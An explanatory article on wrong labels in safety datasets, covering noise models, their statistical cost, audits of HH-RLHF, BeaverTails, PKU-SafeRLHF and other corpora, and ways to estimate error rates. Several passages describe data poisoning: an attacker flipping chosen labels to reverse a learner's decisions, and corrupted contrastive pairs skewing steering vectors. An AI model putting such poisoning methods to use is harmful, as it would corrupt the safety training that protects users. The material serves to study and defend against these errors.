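# How Wrong Labels in Safety Datasets Affect Fine-Tuning, Preference Learning, Probes and Representation Editing

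## Safety labels and the ways they can be wrong

A safety dataset is a collection of texts with labels that record which of them are harmful. Developers use these datasets to train language models to avoid harmful output and to build tools that detect it. People assign some of the labels, language models assign others, and both make mistakes. A dataset has *label noise* when some of its labels are wrong under its own labeling rules. The effect of label noise depends on how many labels are wrong, which ones, and how the developer uses the dataset.

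During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller, chosen dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of target texts the developer supplies, while preference learning raises the probability of one response relative to another.

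Other methods work on the model's *activations*. These are the lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer of the model produces for every token. A researcher can treat the activations at one layer as points in a high-dimensional space and look for a direction that separates harmful texts from harmless ones. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these points while the model stays fixed. A *steering vector* is a direction that the researcher adds to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behavior. Both usually depend on labels, as fine-tuning does.

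### One harmful exchange in four forms

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's house while the family is away, and an assistant replies with working instructions for getting past the lock. Almost any safety policy would count the reply as harmful. The effect of mislabeling it depends on the form in which the method receives the data.

The simplest safety label marks a text as safe or harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team used more than 1.19 million samples labeled this way to fine-tune Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers that screen prompts and responses. If the burglary reply is labeled "safe", training pushes the classifier toward letting such replies through. In a linear probe, the same mistake puts one point on the wrong side of the boundary being fitted.

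Example responses for fine-tuning often have no explicit label. A person or a filter judged each one fit to copy, and that judgment is the label. If the burglary reply is included by mistake, fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in its instructions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that a model fine-tuned on unsafe conversations that annotators marked safe may become harmful. Marking a harmless response unsafe often does less damage, since discarding it removes only one example. The damage is greater if the developer attaches a refusal to every prompt marked harmful, because a harmless question with the wrong label then teaches the model to refuse it.

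A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Here the pair would be the burglary instructions and a refusal, with the refusal marked as better. In a *swapped pair* the marks are reversed, so training rewards the instructions over the refusal.

Contrastive pairs are used to compute a direction in a model's activations. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form as a prompt with two responses, one that shows a behavior and one that does not. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. This *difference of means* is the steering vector. Swapping a pair's labels puts the burglary reply into the harmless average and the refusal into the harmful one, so the pair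 pulls the vector in the opposite direction.

A single text can be mislabeled in two ways. A *false-safe label* marks a harmful text as safe, and a filter trained on many such labels misses harm. A *false-unsafe label* marks a harmless text as harmful, and training on many of these makes a filter block ordinary requests. Widely used harm datasets contain both. The distinction mostly disappears in preference pairs, because swapping the labels promotes the bad response and demotes the good one at the same time.

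### Errors and disagreements

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for tools that find mislabeled data, defines a labeling error as an observed label that differs from the true one. This definition requires a true label, and it is not always clear that one exists when the label concerns harm.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort disagreement among safety annotators by its source. In an *operational failure*, the annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. In *policy ambiguity*, the rules can be read in more than one way, and in *value pluralism*, people disagree about what is harmful. They fitted a small, readable model to each annotator's decisions in DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. The task was to judge the chatbot's response, but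 some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Those labels are errors, since the rules were clear. Other annotators marked a response unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts' reference labels count changing the subject as safe, but the policy does not specify whether it is, so it is hard to say what would make these annotators wrong.

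Annotators also disagree for reasons other than careless reading. In the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, annotators highlight the words that justify their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares the highlights on posts where annotators split between "hate" and "offensive". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in highlighted words was 0.586 for pairs of annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted identical words and still chose different labels. They seem to have applied different thresholds to the same evidence.

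Preference data has the same problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that more than 30% of examples in two public preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that refusals are a frequent cause of disagreement, and that annotators split even over which of two refusals was better. Such a pair may have no correct ranking for a labeling error to reverse.

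Researchers disagree about what counts as a labeling error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts the results of unclear guidelines as noise, because better guidelines would remove them, whereas Oesterling and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from failure. The Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", for texts whose status depends on context or on the policy in force, and treated annotation noise as a separate problem. Defining error by the dataset's own rules is workable, but a label can be correct under those rules and wrong under the policy of a developer who later reuses the dataset. A developer who merges datasets with different policies therefore creates label noise, mostly on borderline texts, even if every annotator was careful.

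The errors that remain can be described using the model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which treats an observed label as the true label plus three kinds of deviation: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's consistent tendencies, and momentary slips from tiredness or distraction. Slips are spread roughly evenly over a dataset, while difficulty and annotator tendencies produce patterns of error. These patterns matter more than the number of errors.

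### Models of label noise

The easiest model of label error to work with is the *uniform flip*, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988. It assumes that every binary label has the same probability of being reversed, the *flip rate* ε, regardless of the text's topic or class.

In *class-dependent noise* the probability of an error depends on the true class and on nothing else about the text. Annotators might miss a fifth of the harmful texts while rarely raising a false alarm. A *transition matrix*, T, holds these probabilities:

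| | Marked harmful | Marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Truly harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The first row shows that of every 100 truly harmful texts, 80 are labeled "harmful" and 20 are labeled "safe". The second row shows that of every 100 truly harmless texts, 5 are labeled "harmful" and 95 are labeled "safe". Each row adds up to 1, and the correct labels lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The false-safe rate is 0.20 and the false-unsafe rate is 0.05. Under uniform flips, both would equal ε. Some papers put the true classes in the columns instead, as *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) does.

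The share of wrong labels among texts marked harmful, or among those marked harmless, depends on how common harm is as well as on the matrix. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful. Annotators with the rates above correctly mark 80 of them as harmful and miss 20. They also mark 45 of the 900 harmless texts as harmful. Across the whole dataset, 65 labels are wrong, or 6.5%. But a developer who uses the 125 texts marked harmful as examples of harm has a set in which 45 texts, or 36%, are harmless.

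*Text-dependent noise*, also called instance-dependent noise, gives each text its own flip rate. A veiled threat is harder to label than a crude slur, although both belong to the harmful class. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that a single transition matrix cannot generate this kind of noise. Theorists make this noise easier to analyze by limiting the flip rates. Diochnos (2026) describes two such limits in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. *Massart noise* keeps every text's flip rate below a fixed bound that is less than one half, while *Tsybakov noise* lets the rate approach one half as long as few texts are that noisy. Practitioners often assume class-dependent noise anyway, and the 2026 paper on estimating the matrix reports that this assumption has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between examples. As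 a compromise, Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts and treating the matrix as constant within each group.

Deliberate corruption is the hardest case. Diochnos distinguishes it from noise by who picks the examples. Under noise, chance determines which examples can be corrupted, even if an adversary then decides what to do with them. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker chooses which examples to change, up to a limit. Anderson and colleagues study a version for steering data, in which the attacker replaces some contrastive pairs with pairs that demonstrate a different behavior.

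### What uniform flips cost

Write +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. Let y be the true label and ỹ the observed one. With probability 1 − ε the observed label equals y, and with probability ε it equals −y, so its expected value is

E[ỹ | y] = (1 − ε)·y + ε·(−y) = (1 − 2ε)·y.

When labels are coded as +1 and −1, a flip rate of 0.2 shrinks the average label to 0.6 of its original size but leaves its sign correct, because the wrong labels cancel only some of the right ones. At a flip rate of 0.5 they cancel completely, and the average is zero.

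The price is data. Suppose a method averages over N examples to measure how strongly some activation goes with the label. Flips shrink that signal by the factor 1 − 2ε. They barely change the scatter of the individual examples when the signal in each one is weak, since every label is still +1 or −1. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of examples. Clean data therefore give a ratio of signal to error proportional to √N, and N′ noisy examples give one proportional to (1 − 2ε)√N′. Setting the two equal yields

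N′ = N / (1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate ε | Signal left (1 − 2ε) | Examples needed, relative to clean data | To match 10,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times | about 15,600 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times | about 27,800 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 62,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times | 250,000 |

As more labels are flipped at random, the amount of data needed to compensate rises slowly at first and then steeply. A developer with plenty of data can tolerate a 10% flip rate, but a 40% rate requires 25 times as much data as correct labels would.

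The same factor, 1 − 2ε, also affects the choice between classifiers. Let R be a classifier's true error rate. The classifier disagrees with an observed label when exactly one of them is wrong, so its apparent error rate is (1 − ε)R + ε(1 − R), which simplifies to ε + (1 − 2ε)R. At a flip rate of 0.2, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 15% appear to have error rates of 23% and 29%. Both apparent rates are high, but the better classifier still has the lower one. Diochnos proves that picking the classifier with the fewest disagreements works for any flip rate below one half, given enough examples. The number of examples that suffices in his proof grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

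Asking several annotators about each text does not avoid the need for more labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) shows that the number of votes needed for a reliable majority grows by the same factor, and that under its bounds this approach takes slightly more labels in total than collecting single labels on more texts.

All of this assumes a method that averages over its examples and cannot memorize them. Large networks can memorize their examples, and Goswami and colleagues note that such networks can reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels. In image experiments in *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024), a large network trained end to end lost accuracy as the flip rate rose, while a linear classifier on features fixed in advance held nearly steady until the noise became extreme.

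### Why the cancelling fails when errors follow a pattern

Class-dependent noise adds a bias that more data cannot remove. If α is the false-safe rate and β is the false-unsafe rate, the expected label is (1 − α − β)·y + (β − α). The first term is the familiar shrinkage. The second is a constant shift toward one class, and with the rates in the matrix above it equals −0.15, which favors "safe". If the rules would class a borderline text as harmful with probability p, annotators mark it harmful with probability 0.05 + 0.75p, which exceeds one half only when p exceeds 0.6. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly will therefore label as safe texts that are 55% likely to be harmful, however many examples it is trained on.

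Label noise doesn't change the best classifier's decision on clear-cut texts as long as both error rates are below one half. The requirement is stricter for borderline texts. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that noise leaves the best classifier unchanged for every distribution of texts only if, at each text, labels from the two classes are equally likely to be flipped, with a probability below one half.

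Flip rates that vary from text to text can pass that test and still bias a simple method such as averaging. Each text counts in the average with weight 1 − 2ε(x), where ε(x) is its flip rate. Crude slurs with a flip rate of 0.02 keep 96% of their weight, while veiled threats with a flip rate of 0.4 keep 20%. A single direction computed from such data is therefore skewed toward the kinds of harm that annotators recognize easily.

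Once a group's flip rate passes one half, its weight turns negative and more data makes the result more confidently wrong. The overall error rate may still be low. If veiled threats make up 5% of a corpus and annotators mislabel 60% of them but only 2% of everything else, the overall error rate is 4.9%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues show that where the noisy labels favor the wrong class, no method trained only on those labels can guarantee better results than guessing without further assumptions. The overall error rate can also be high when the labels favor the wrong class on few examples. In one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, about 40% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong class is more likely to be chosen than the right one on at most 4% of the images.

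An attacker can create such a group on purpose. Diochnos shows that an adversary who can only flip labels, and only on randomly selected examples, is no harder to withstand than random flips, provided some available classifier fits the clean labels perfectly. But if the adversary can also replace the text, a learner can guarantee an error rate below 5% only if less than about 4.8% of examples are corrupted, because at that rate the adversary can show a rare text with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one.

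An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do harm without changing any texts. Diochnos constructs a case in which a learner groups strings of bits by their number of ones and gives each group its majority label. The attacker picks groups that together make up just over 10% of the data and flips slightly more than half the labels in each. This reverses the majority label in each chosen group, so the learner mislabels every string in it. Flipping little more than 5% of all labels therefore causes an error rate of at least 10%. Flipping 5% of the labels uniformly at random would instead raise the amount of data needed by about 23%.

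## The errors found in widely used harm datasets

Wrong labels can cluster on particular texts even without an attacker. Some of the clustering comes from how a dataset's makers collect labels, and some from how later users convert those labels into "safe" and "harmful". Safety researchers reuse the same few datasets, so errors in one dataset can affect many models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) counts more than 200 models trained on one of them, Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

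### How annotators labeled the data

HH-RLHF consists of preference pairs from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and compared two responses at a time. In the helpful part, about 73% of the dataset, they asked for advice and picked the more helpful response. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, disregarding everything else. Anthropic deliberately gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm.

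Anthropic's red-team dataset, which Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022, contains about 40,000 conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot. Each conversation has a single harm score on a five-level scale.

BeaverTails, which builds on Anthropic's data, has more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same question, once for harmfulness and once for helpfulness. Its sibling dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, also has separate judgments of harmfulness and helpfulness (Ji, Hong and colleagues, *PKU-SAFERLHF*, 2025). Each of its 265,000 question-and-answer pairs has safety labels that cover 19 categories and three levels of severity.

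Civil Comments contains about two million online comments. Around ten annotators judged each comment in seven categories, including threat, insult and general toxicity, and the dataset records the share of annotators who saw harm.

The BeaverTails rule favors false-unsafe labels because a flag in any one of 14 categories makes an answer unsafe. If an annotator raises a false alarm in 1% of cases for each category, independently of the others, a harmless answer's chance of an unsafe label is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. A harmful answer gets a safe label only if the annotator misses every category it belongs to. This would be class-dependent noise if all harmless answers were equally easy to misjudge, but answers that mention crime probably attract more false alarms than recipes do. Zhu and colleagues, who looked for errors in all of these datasets, give an example from BeaverTails in which the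 answer to a question about hacking Amazon for free books was that nobody can do so legally, and its label was "unsafe".

### A relative label read as an absolute one

Suppose two responses both explain how to get past a neighbor's lock, and one leaves out a step. An annotator correctly marks the incomplete one as less harmful. A developer who reads "less harmful" as "safe" creates a false-safe label.

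In HH-RLHF, the responses labelled less harmful are often still harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues re-read about 4,200 of them, a random tenth of those crowdworkers had chosen. They found only 11.8% acceptable, because the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had picked them because the alternative was worse.

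These are also judgments, and one person made most of them. When a second reader reviewed 400 conversations, the overall shares hardly changed, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.50. Given those shares, the two readers must have agreed on roughly 70% of the conversations. The estimate that over two-fifths of the chosen responses are harmful is more reliable than the judgment of any single response.

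An audit by a language model gives a similar figure. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaned version of HH-RLHF called CHH-RLHF. To make it, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair four times, then sorted the pairs into six categories. GPT-4 agreed with the original order at least three times in "same" pairs, preferred the other response at least three times in "opposite" pairs, and split two to two in "vague" pairs. "Toxic" pairs had a harmful chosen response. The other two categories were pairs with identical responses and pairs with an empty one. Liu and colleagues kept only the "same" and "opposite" pairs.

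| Part of HH-RLHF | Pairs | Same | Opposite | Toxic | Vague | Identical or empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless test set | 2,307 | 34.6% | 21.0% | 39.1% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Helpful test set (base) | 2,341 | 72.9% | 23.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Training set | 76,256 | 67.8% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

The toxic share of the harmless test set, 39.1%, is close to the 43.7% that human readers found. The "opposite" column is harder to interpret. GPT-4 was told to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the crowdworkers in the harmless part had considered only harm, so some reversals reflect this difference in criteria. The prompt also always put the original winner first, so any bias toward one position would shift the count. The training set that Liu and colleagues audited has fewer than half of the full dataset's 160,800 training pairs, and its toxic share matches the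 helpful data's. It probably contains little from the harmless part. If so, the 27.5% mostly reflects judgments of helpfulness.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response in samples of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. It classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. They kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe, which left 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs.

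Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as effectively inverted, and illustrate this with a pair in which the chosen response helps a driver hide a license plate and the rejected one does not. Their own totals suggest that such pairs are rare. The share of unsafe chosen responses, the share of safe rejected responses and the share of pairs kept together determine how often each combination occurs:

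| Combination | PKU-SafeRLHF sample (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF sample (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Very few pairs are in the wrong order. In most, both responses belong to the same class, and the original label records only which was better. The figures for reversed pairs are rough because they are smaller than the classifier's error rate. Kumar and colleagues compared the classifier, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 200 other responses and found 14 disagreements. In 13 of them, GPT-4o-mini had labelled a harmful response safe. If it made the same kind of mistake on the training data, the true share of unsafe chosen responses is higher than 82.2%, and the true share of safe rejected responses is lower than 87.2%. It also applied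 a short policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, and neither dataset's annotators had used that policy.

The choice of samples also matters. PKU-Alignment's download page, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), lists 164,000 rows in the main release, about four times as many as in the sample behind the 82.2%. The HH-RLHF sample is the "single-turn subset", and it must include helpfulness data, because the harmless part has only about 44,800 pairs, including its test set, by Chehbouni and colleagues' counts. At least 4,500 of the sample's 49,388 pairs therefore come from the helpful part, and probably far more, since many of the harmless conversations run to several turns. Kumar and colleagues explain the 87.2% by saying that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful. This is true only of the helpful part, where one would expect rejected responses to be harmless.

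The cost of misreading these labels is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer splits every pair into two separate examples and marks the chosen response safe and the rejected one harmful. Whenever both responses belong to the same class, exactly one of the new labels is wrong. When the pair is in reverse order, both are. If s is the share of same-class pairs and r the share of reversed pairs, the share of wrong labels is

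s/2 + r.

This gives 42% for the PKU-SafeRLHF sample and 47% for the HH-RLHF sample, not far from the 50% that random labeling would produce. Zhu and colleagues split Anthropic's harmless pairs this way for one experiment, and they also estimated statistically that the resulting labels were near chance.

Splitting the PKU-SafeRLHF sample would produce almost only false-safe labels, while splitting the HH-RLHF sample would produce mostly false-unsafe ones. In both cases, the chance of a wrong label depends on the text. A mildly harmful response is often preferred over the other response in its pair and so receives a false-safe label, while an extremely harmful one rarely is.

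Developers can avoid the problem when a dataset also has absolute labels, as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF do. For a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues matched safe BeaverTails answers with unsafe answers to the same question, producing 45,175 pairs. Each pair has one answer labeled safe and one labeled unsafe, but its accuracy still depends on those labels being correct.

### One label for a whole conversation

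A red-team conversation may begin with small talk and turn harmful only at the end, but its score applies to the whole conversation. To get more examples, Zhu and colleagues also cut the conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the conversation it came from. In one exchange labeled "harmful", a user asks for help with a plan, and the assistant asks what kind of help the user needs.

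If one exchange out of five is harmful, this procedure creates four false-unsafe labels. It can also create false-safe labels. Zhu and colleagues counted the two lowest of the five score levels as harmless, so a harmful reply in an otherwise mild conversation is labeled safe along with the rest.

These errors are text-dependent, since they fall mainly on greetings, clarifying questions and other ordinary turns from conversations that later became harmful. A classifier could learn from them that an offer of help is a sign of danger. Even a careful reader could not determine the right label for some fragments, such as "Yes, use twice as much", which may be harmful or harmless depending on the turns that the split removed.

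### A share of votes cut at a threshold

Civil Comments records the share of annotators who voted for each label, but most methods need two classes, so users of the dataset have to choose a threshold. Zhu and colleagues set it at 0.3 for general toxicity and at 0.1 for several narrower categories, including severe toxicity. With ten annotators, a threshold of 0.1 means one vote is enough to put a comment in the category.

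The table shows the effect of moving the cut for two imaginary comments. The first is harmless, and each annotator has a 5% chance of marking it harmful. The second is a veiled insult that is harmful under the rules, but only 20% of annotators recognize it. The ten annotators vote independently.

| Votes needed out of 10 | Harmless comment marked harmful | Veiled insult marked harmful |
|---|---|---|
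| 1 | 40% | 89% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 32% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 3.3% |

A low threshold for labeling a comment unsafe turns one annotator's mistake into a false-unsafe label, while a high threshold gives subtly harmful comments false-safe labels. A low threshold can produce many errors in a corpus like this one, where harmless comments outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one. The errors depend on the text, since veiled insults get fewer votes than crude ones. They may still look class-dependent in a summary, because most errors at each threshold fall in one class.

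### Tagging by keyword

Labeling text by looking for offensive words is fast, but it goes wrong when someone quotes a slur to object to it or makes a threat in polite language. These errors are also text-dependent.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) of FutureAGI report finding many such labels when they merged public datasets with private company data to train a safety filter. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro review every label in context, and checked samples of its proposals by hand. It changed 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels, 9,738 from unsafe to safe and only 341 from safe to unsafe. The final class counts imply that it overturned about a third of the original unsafe labels and about 2% of the safe ones.

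Some of the changes probably reflect different labeling rules rather than keyword errors, because Avinash and colleagues had to map the labels of many datasets onto four categories of their own. They cite controlled studies in which ignoring context led to the wrong label for about 5% of posts. Still, one would expect this lopsided result from keyword tagging, which catches nearly every text containing a listed word, including harmless ones.

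Labels from automatic toxicity scorers may have a similar bias because these scorers rely heavily on keywords. *Toxicity Inspector* (Althunayan, Bahlas and colleagues, 2023) reports on an evaluator who corrected two sets of labels for the same English hate-speech comments. On average, the evaluator corrected about 14% of the labels from a human majority vote and 32% of those from the Perspective API, a widely used scorer. For Arabic comments, the rates were closer, at 18% and 22%.

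### Re-reading labels one at a time

Some labels are already wrong in the original datasets, before anyone converts or misreads them. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a system in which language models debate whether a response violates a written policy. Three human auditors re-read the cases in which the system disagreed with existing labels. They unanimously overturned 14.67% of the labels in a sample of 150 from BeaverTails and 14.44% in a sample of 270 from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations.

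Nobody re-read the labels that the system agreed with, so the auditors could have missed errors that both the system and the original annotators made. The samples are also small: for BeaverTails, 22 overturned labels out of 150 is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 21%. And some of the "errors" come from a change of policy. In another dataset, for example, one response recommended cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes. The original annotators marked it safe, but *CourtGuard* counts it as unsafe because its policy forbids false information presented as fact.

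Some newer datasets look much cleaner. Before the release of *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded actions by AI agents, five human reviewers with a shared guideline audited the full dataset. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five recordings, four of them from unsafe to safe. An automatic pipeline had generated the recordings, and rules and language models had already filtered out doubtful ones. The reviewers also started from an existing label and changed it only if the recording did not support it, which favors leaving labels alone. The low count is encouraging, but independent readers might agree less often.

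### Disagreement between raters

All of these audits compare one judgment with another, and the second is not always better. DICES, the set of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety, shows in more detail how judgments vary. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), it has over 2.5 million ratings of only 1,340 conversations. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that the makers of DICES balanced the demographic groups among raters and treated differences of opinion as diversity instead of bias.

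Disagreement also varies with the kind of text, even under a single written policy. In a separate study for *CourtGuard*, three annotators judged responses to nine types of prompt, most of them attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. On average, they agreed unanimously on 87.7% of the responses to each type. The rate was 100% for ordinary instruction-following but only 64% for Puzzler, an attack that hides its purpose behind indirect clues. Majority labels are therefore least reliable for disguised harm, which safety filters most need to be trained to detect.

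One way to handle disagreement between raters is to store the distribution of their ratings instead of a single label. If 40% of people consider a reply harmful, a majority vote gives it the same safe label as a reply nobody objects to. The majority label is also unreliable when few people vote. A panel of three drawn at random from that population would mark the reply harmful 35% of the time, while a panel of 123, the number who rated each conversation in the smaller part of DICES, would do so about 1% of the time. A classifier can also learn from the shares directly. With a target of 0.4, the usual training loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.4, so its output reflects the disagreement.

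However, collecting enough judgments for a good distribution is expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that about ten judgments per comment in Civil Comments cost roughly two million dollars, and at the same price 123 judgments per comment would have cost about 25 million. A distribution also preserves mistakes along with sincere opinions. *DICES Dataset* lists separating mistakes from opinions as unfinished work, along with deciding how disagreement should affect safety decisions.

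The practical objection is that somebody has to decide. A filter either blocks a reply or lets it through, and a developer either includes a response in the fine-tuning data or leaves it out. Keeping the distribution does not remove this decision, but it lets the developer make it later, with the costs in view. Suppose that letting a harmful reply through costs M and blocking a harmless one costs B, and treat the share of raters who see harm, p, as the probability that the reply is harmful. Blocking is cheaper when p·M exceeds (1 − p)·B, that is, when

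p > B / (B + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a missed harm is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 0.1, so one vote out of ten can reasonably justify blocking. Treating p as a probability makes sense when raters are uncertain about a fact, such as whether instructions for making a weapon would work, but less so when they disagree about values. If 40% of people find a joke about religion harmful, the formula can still produce a decision, but the developer has to choose whose objections count and how much.

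## Estimating how many labels are wrong

The true labels in a harm dataset are unknown, so every estimate of its error rate relies on a substitute for them, such as an expert's reading of a sample, a second annotator's labels, a classifier's predictions, or the labels of similar texts. Mistakes in the substitute raise the estimate when they make correct labels look wrong, and lower it when they repeat the dataset's own errors.

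### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, the developer draws a random sample of labeled texts, has an expert relabel them without seeing the original labels, and counts the disagreements. If the expert disagrees with 24 of 400 labels, the estimated error rate is 6%. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true rate in 95% of such audits, runs from about 4.1% to 8.8%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many labels. If the expert finds no errors in 100 labels, the developer can rule out only error rates above about 3%.

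It is usually better to sample each class separately. Suppose a corpus has 90,000 texts marked safe and 10,000 marked unsafe. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 texts marked unsafe, so the developer draws 200 from each class instead. The expert finds that 2% of the safe labels and 30% of the unsafe labels are wrong. Scaled to the whole corpus, these rates give about 1,800 harmful texts marked safe and 3,000 safe texts marked unsafe, for an overall error rate of 4.8%. The corpus would then contain about 8,800 harmful texts, of which annotators missed about 20%. That 20% is uncertain because it rests on four errors in 200 labels, which is compatible with anything from about 700 to 4,500 harmful texts marked safe.

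An audit requires no assumption about which texts are more likely to be mislabeled, because random sampling covers every kind of text in proportion to its frequency. However, the estimate is only accurate if the expert rarely makes mistakes. If the true error rate is ρ and the expert independently misjudges a share a of the texts, the expert's labels disagree with the dataset's at a rate of a + (1 − 2a)ρ. With both rates at 5%, the audit's estimate is 9.5%, nearly double the true figure. The same expert would inflate the estimate by a larger factor if the dataset had fewer wrong labels.

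### Comparing annotators with each other

Two annotators who label the same text disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If they make errors independently and each has error rate e, they disagree at a rate of

d = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

Solving for the error rate e gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, where d is the disagreement rate. If two annotators disagree on 18% of texts, each mislabels about 10% of them. This estimate doesn't require knowing which annotator was right.

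The same reasoning works for three annotators, who all agree with probability 1 − 3e(1 − e). In the *CourtGuard* study, all three agreed on 64% of responses to the disguised attack Puzzler. If their errors were independent, each annotator was wrong about 14% of the time, and their majority vote about 5%.

Annotators usually differ in skill, and three of them are enough to estimate a separate error rate for each. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the average product of two annotators' labels is 1 − 2d. If errors are independent and equally likely in both classes, it also equals (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Combining the three possible pairings gives

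(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃).

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 disagree on 14% of texts, 1 and 3 on 23%, and 2 and 3 on 26%. The right-hand side is 0.81, so annotator 1 has an error rate of 5%. The corresponding equations give 10% for annotator 2 and 20% for annotator 3.

Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general model in 1979. It gives each annotator a separate transition matrix, so it can describe someone who often misses harmful text but rarely labels harmless text as harmful. The input is a record of who gave which label to which text. The usual procedure starts by treating the majority votes as the true labels and estimating each annotator's matrix from them. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability that each text is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

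The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of all texts are harmful, one annotator errs 5% of the time, and two others each err 20% of the time. If the first annotator marks a text harmful and the other two mark it safe, the odds that it is harmful are (0.95/0.05) × (0.20/0.80) × (0.20/0.80), or about 1.19 to 1, a probability of 54%.

All of these methods fail when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose each annotator slips at random on 5% of texts, and 8% of texts are disguised so well that they mislead everyone who doesn't slip. Two annotators still disagree on only 9.5% of texts, so the formula gives an error rate of 5%, when the true rate is about 12%. Safety data probably contain many such texts. Puzzler's indirect clues could easily mislead all three annotators, in which case the 14% is too low. Error estimates are also too low when several annotators misunderstand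 the guidelines in the same way. The Dawid-Skene model also treats someone with minority values as inaccurate, because it allows only one true label per text.

### Comparing labels with a classifier's predictions

Many datasets have only one label per text, so there is no second annotator to compare against. *Confident learning* uses a classifier instead. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied it to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

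The method needs the labels and predicted probabilities from a classifier that did not train on the labels it is predicting. To get these probabilities, the developer splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a classifier trained on the others. The developer then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class among texts labeled with it. A text whose probability for a class reaches the threshold counts as a confident member of that class, whatever its label.

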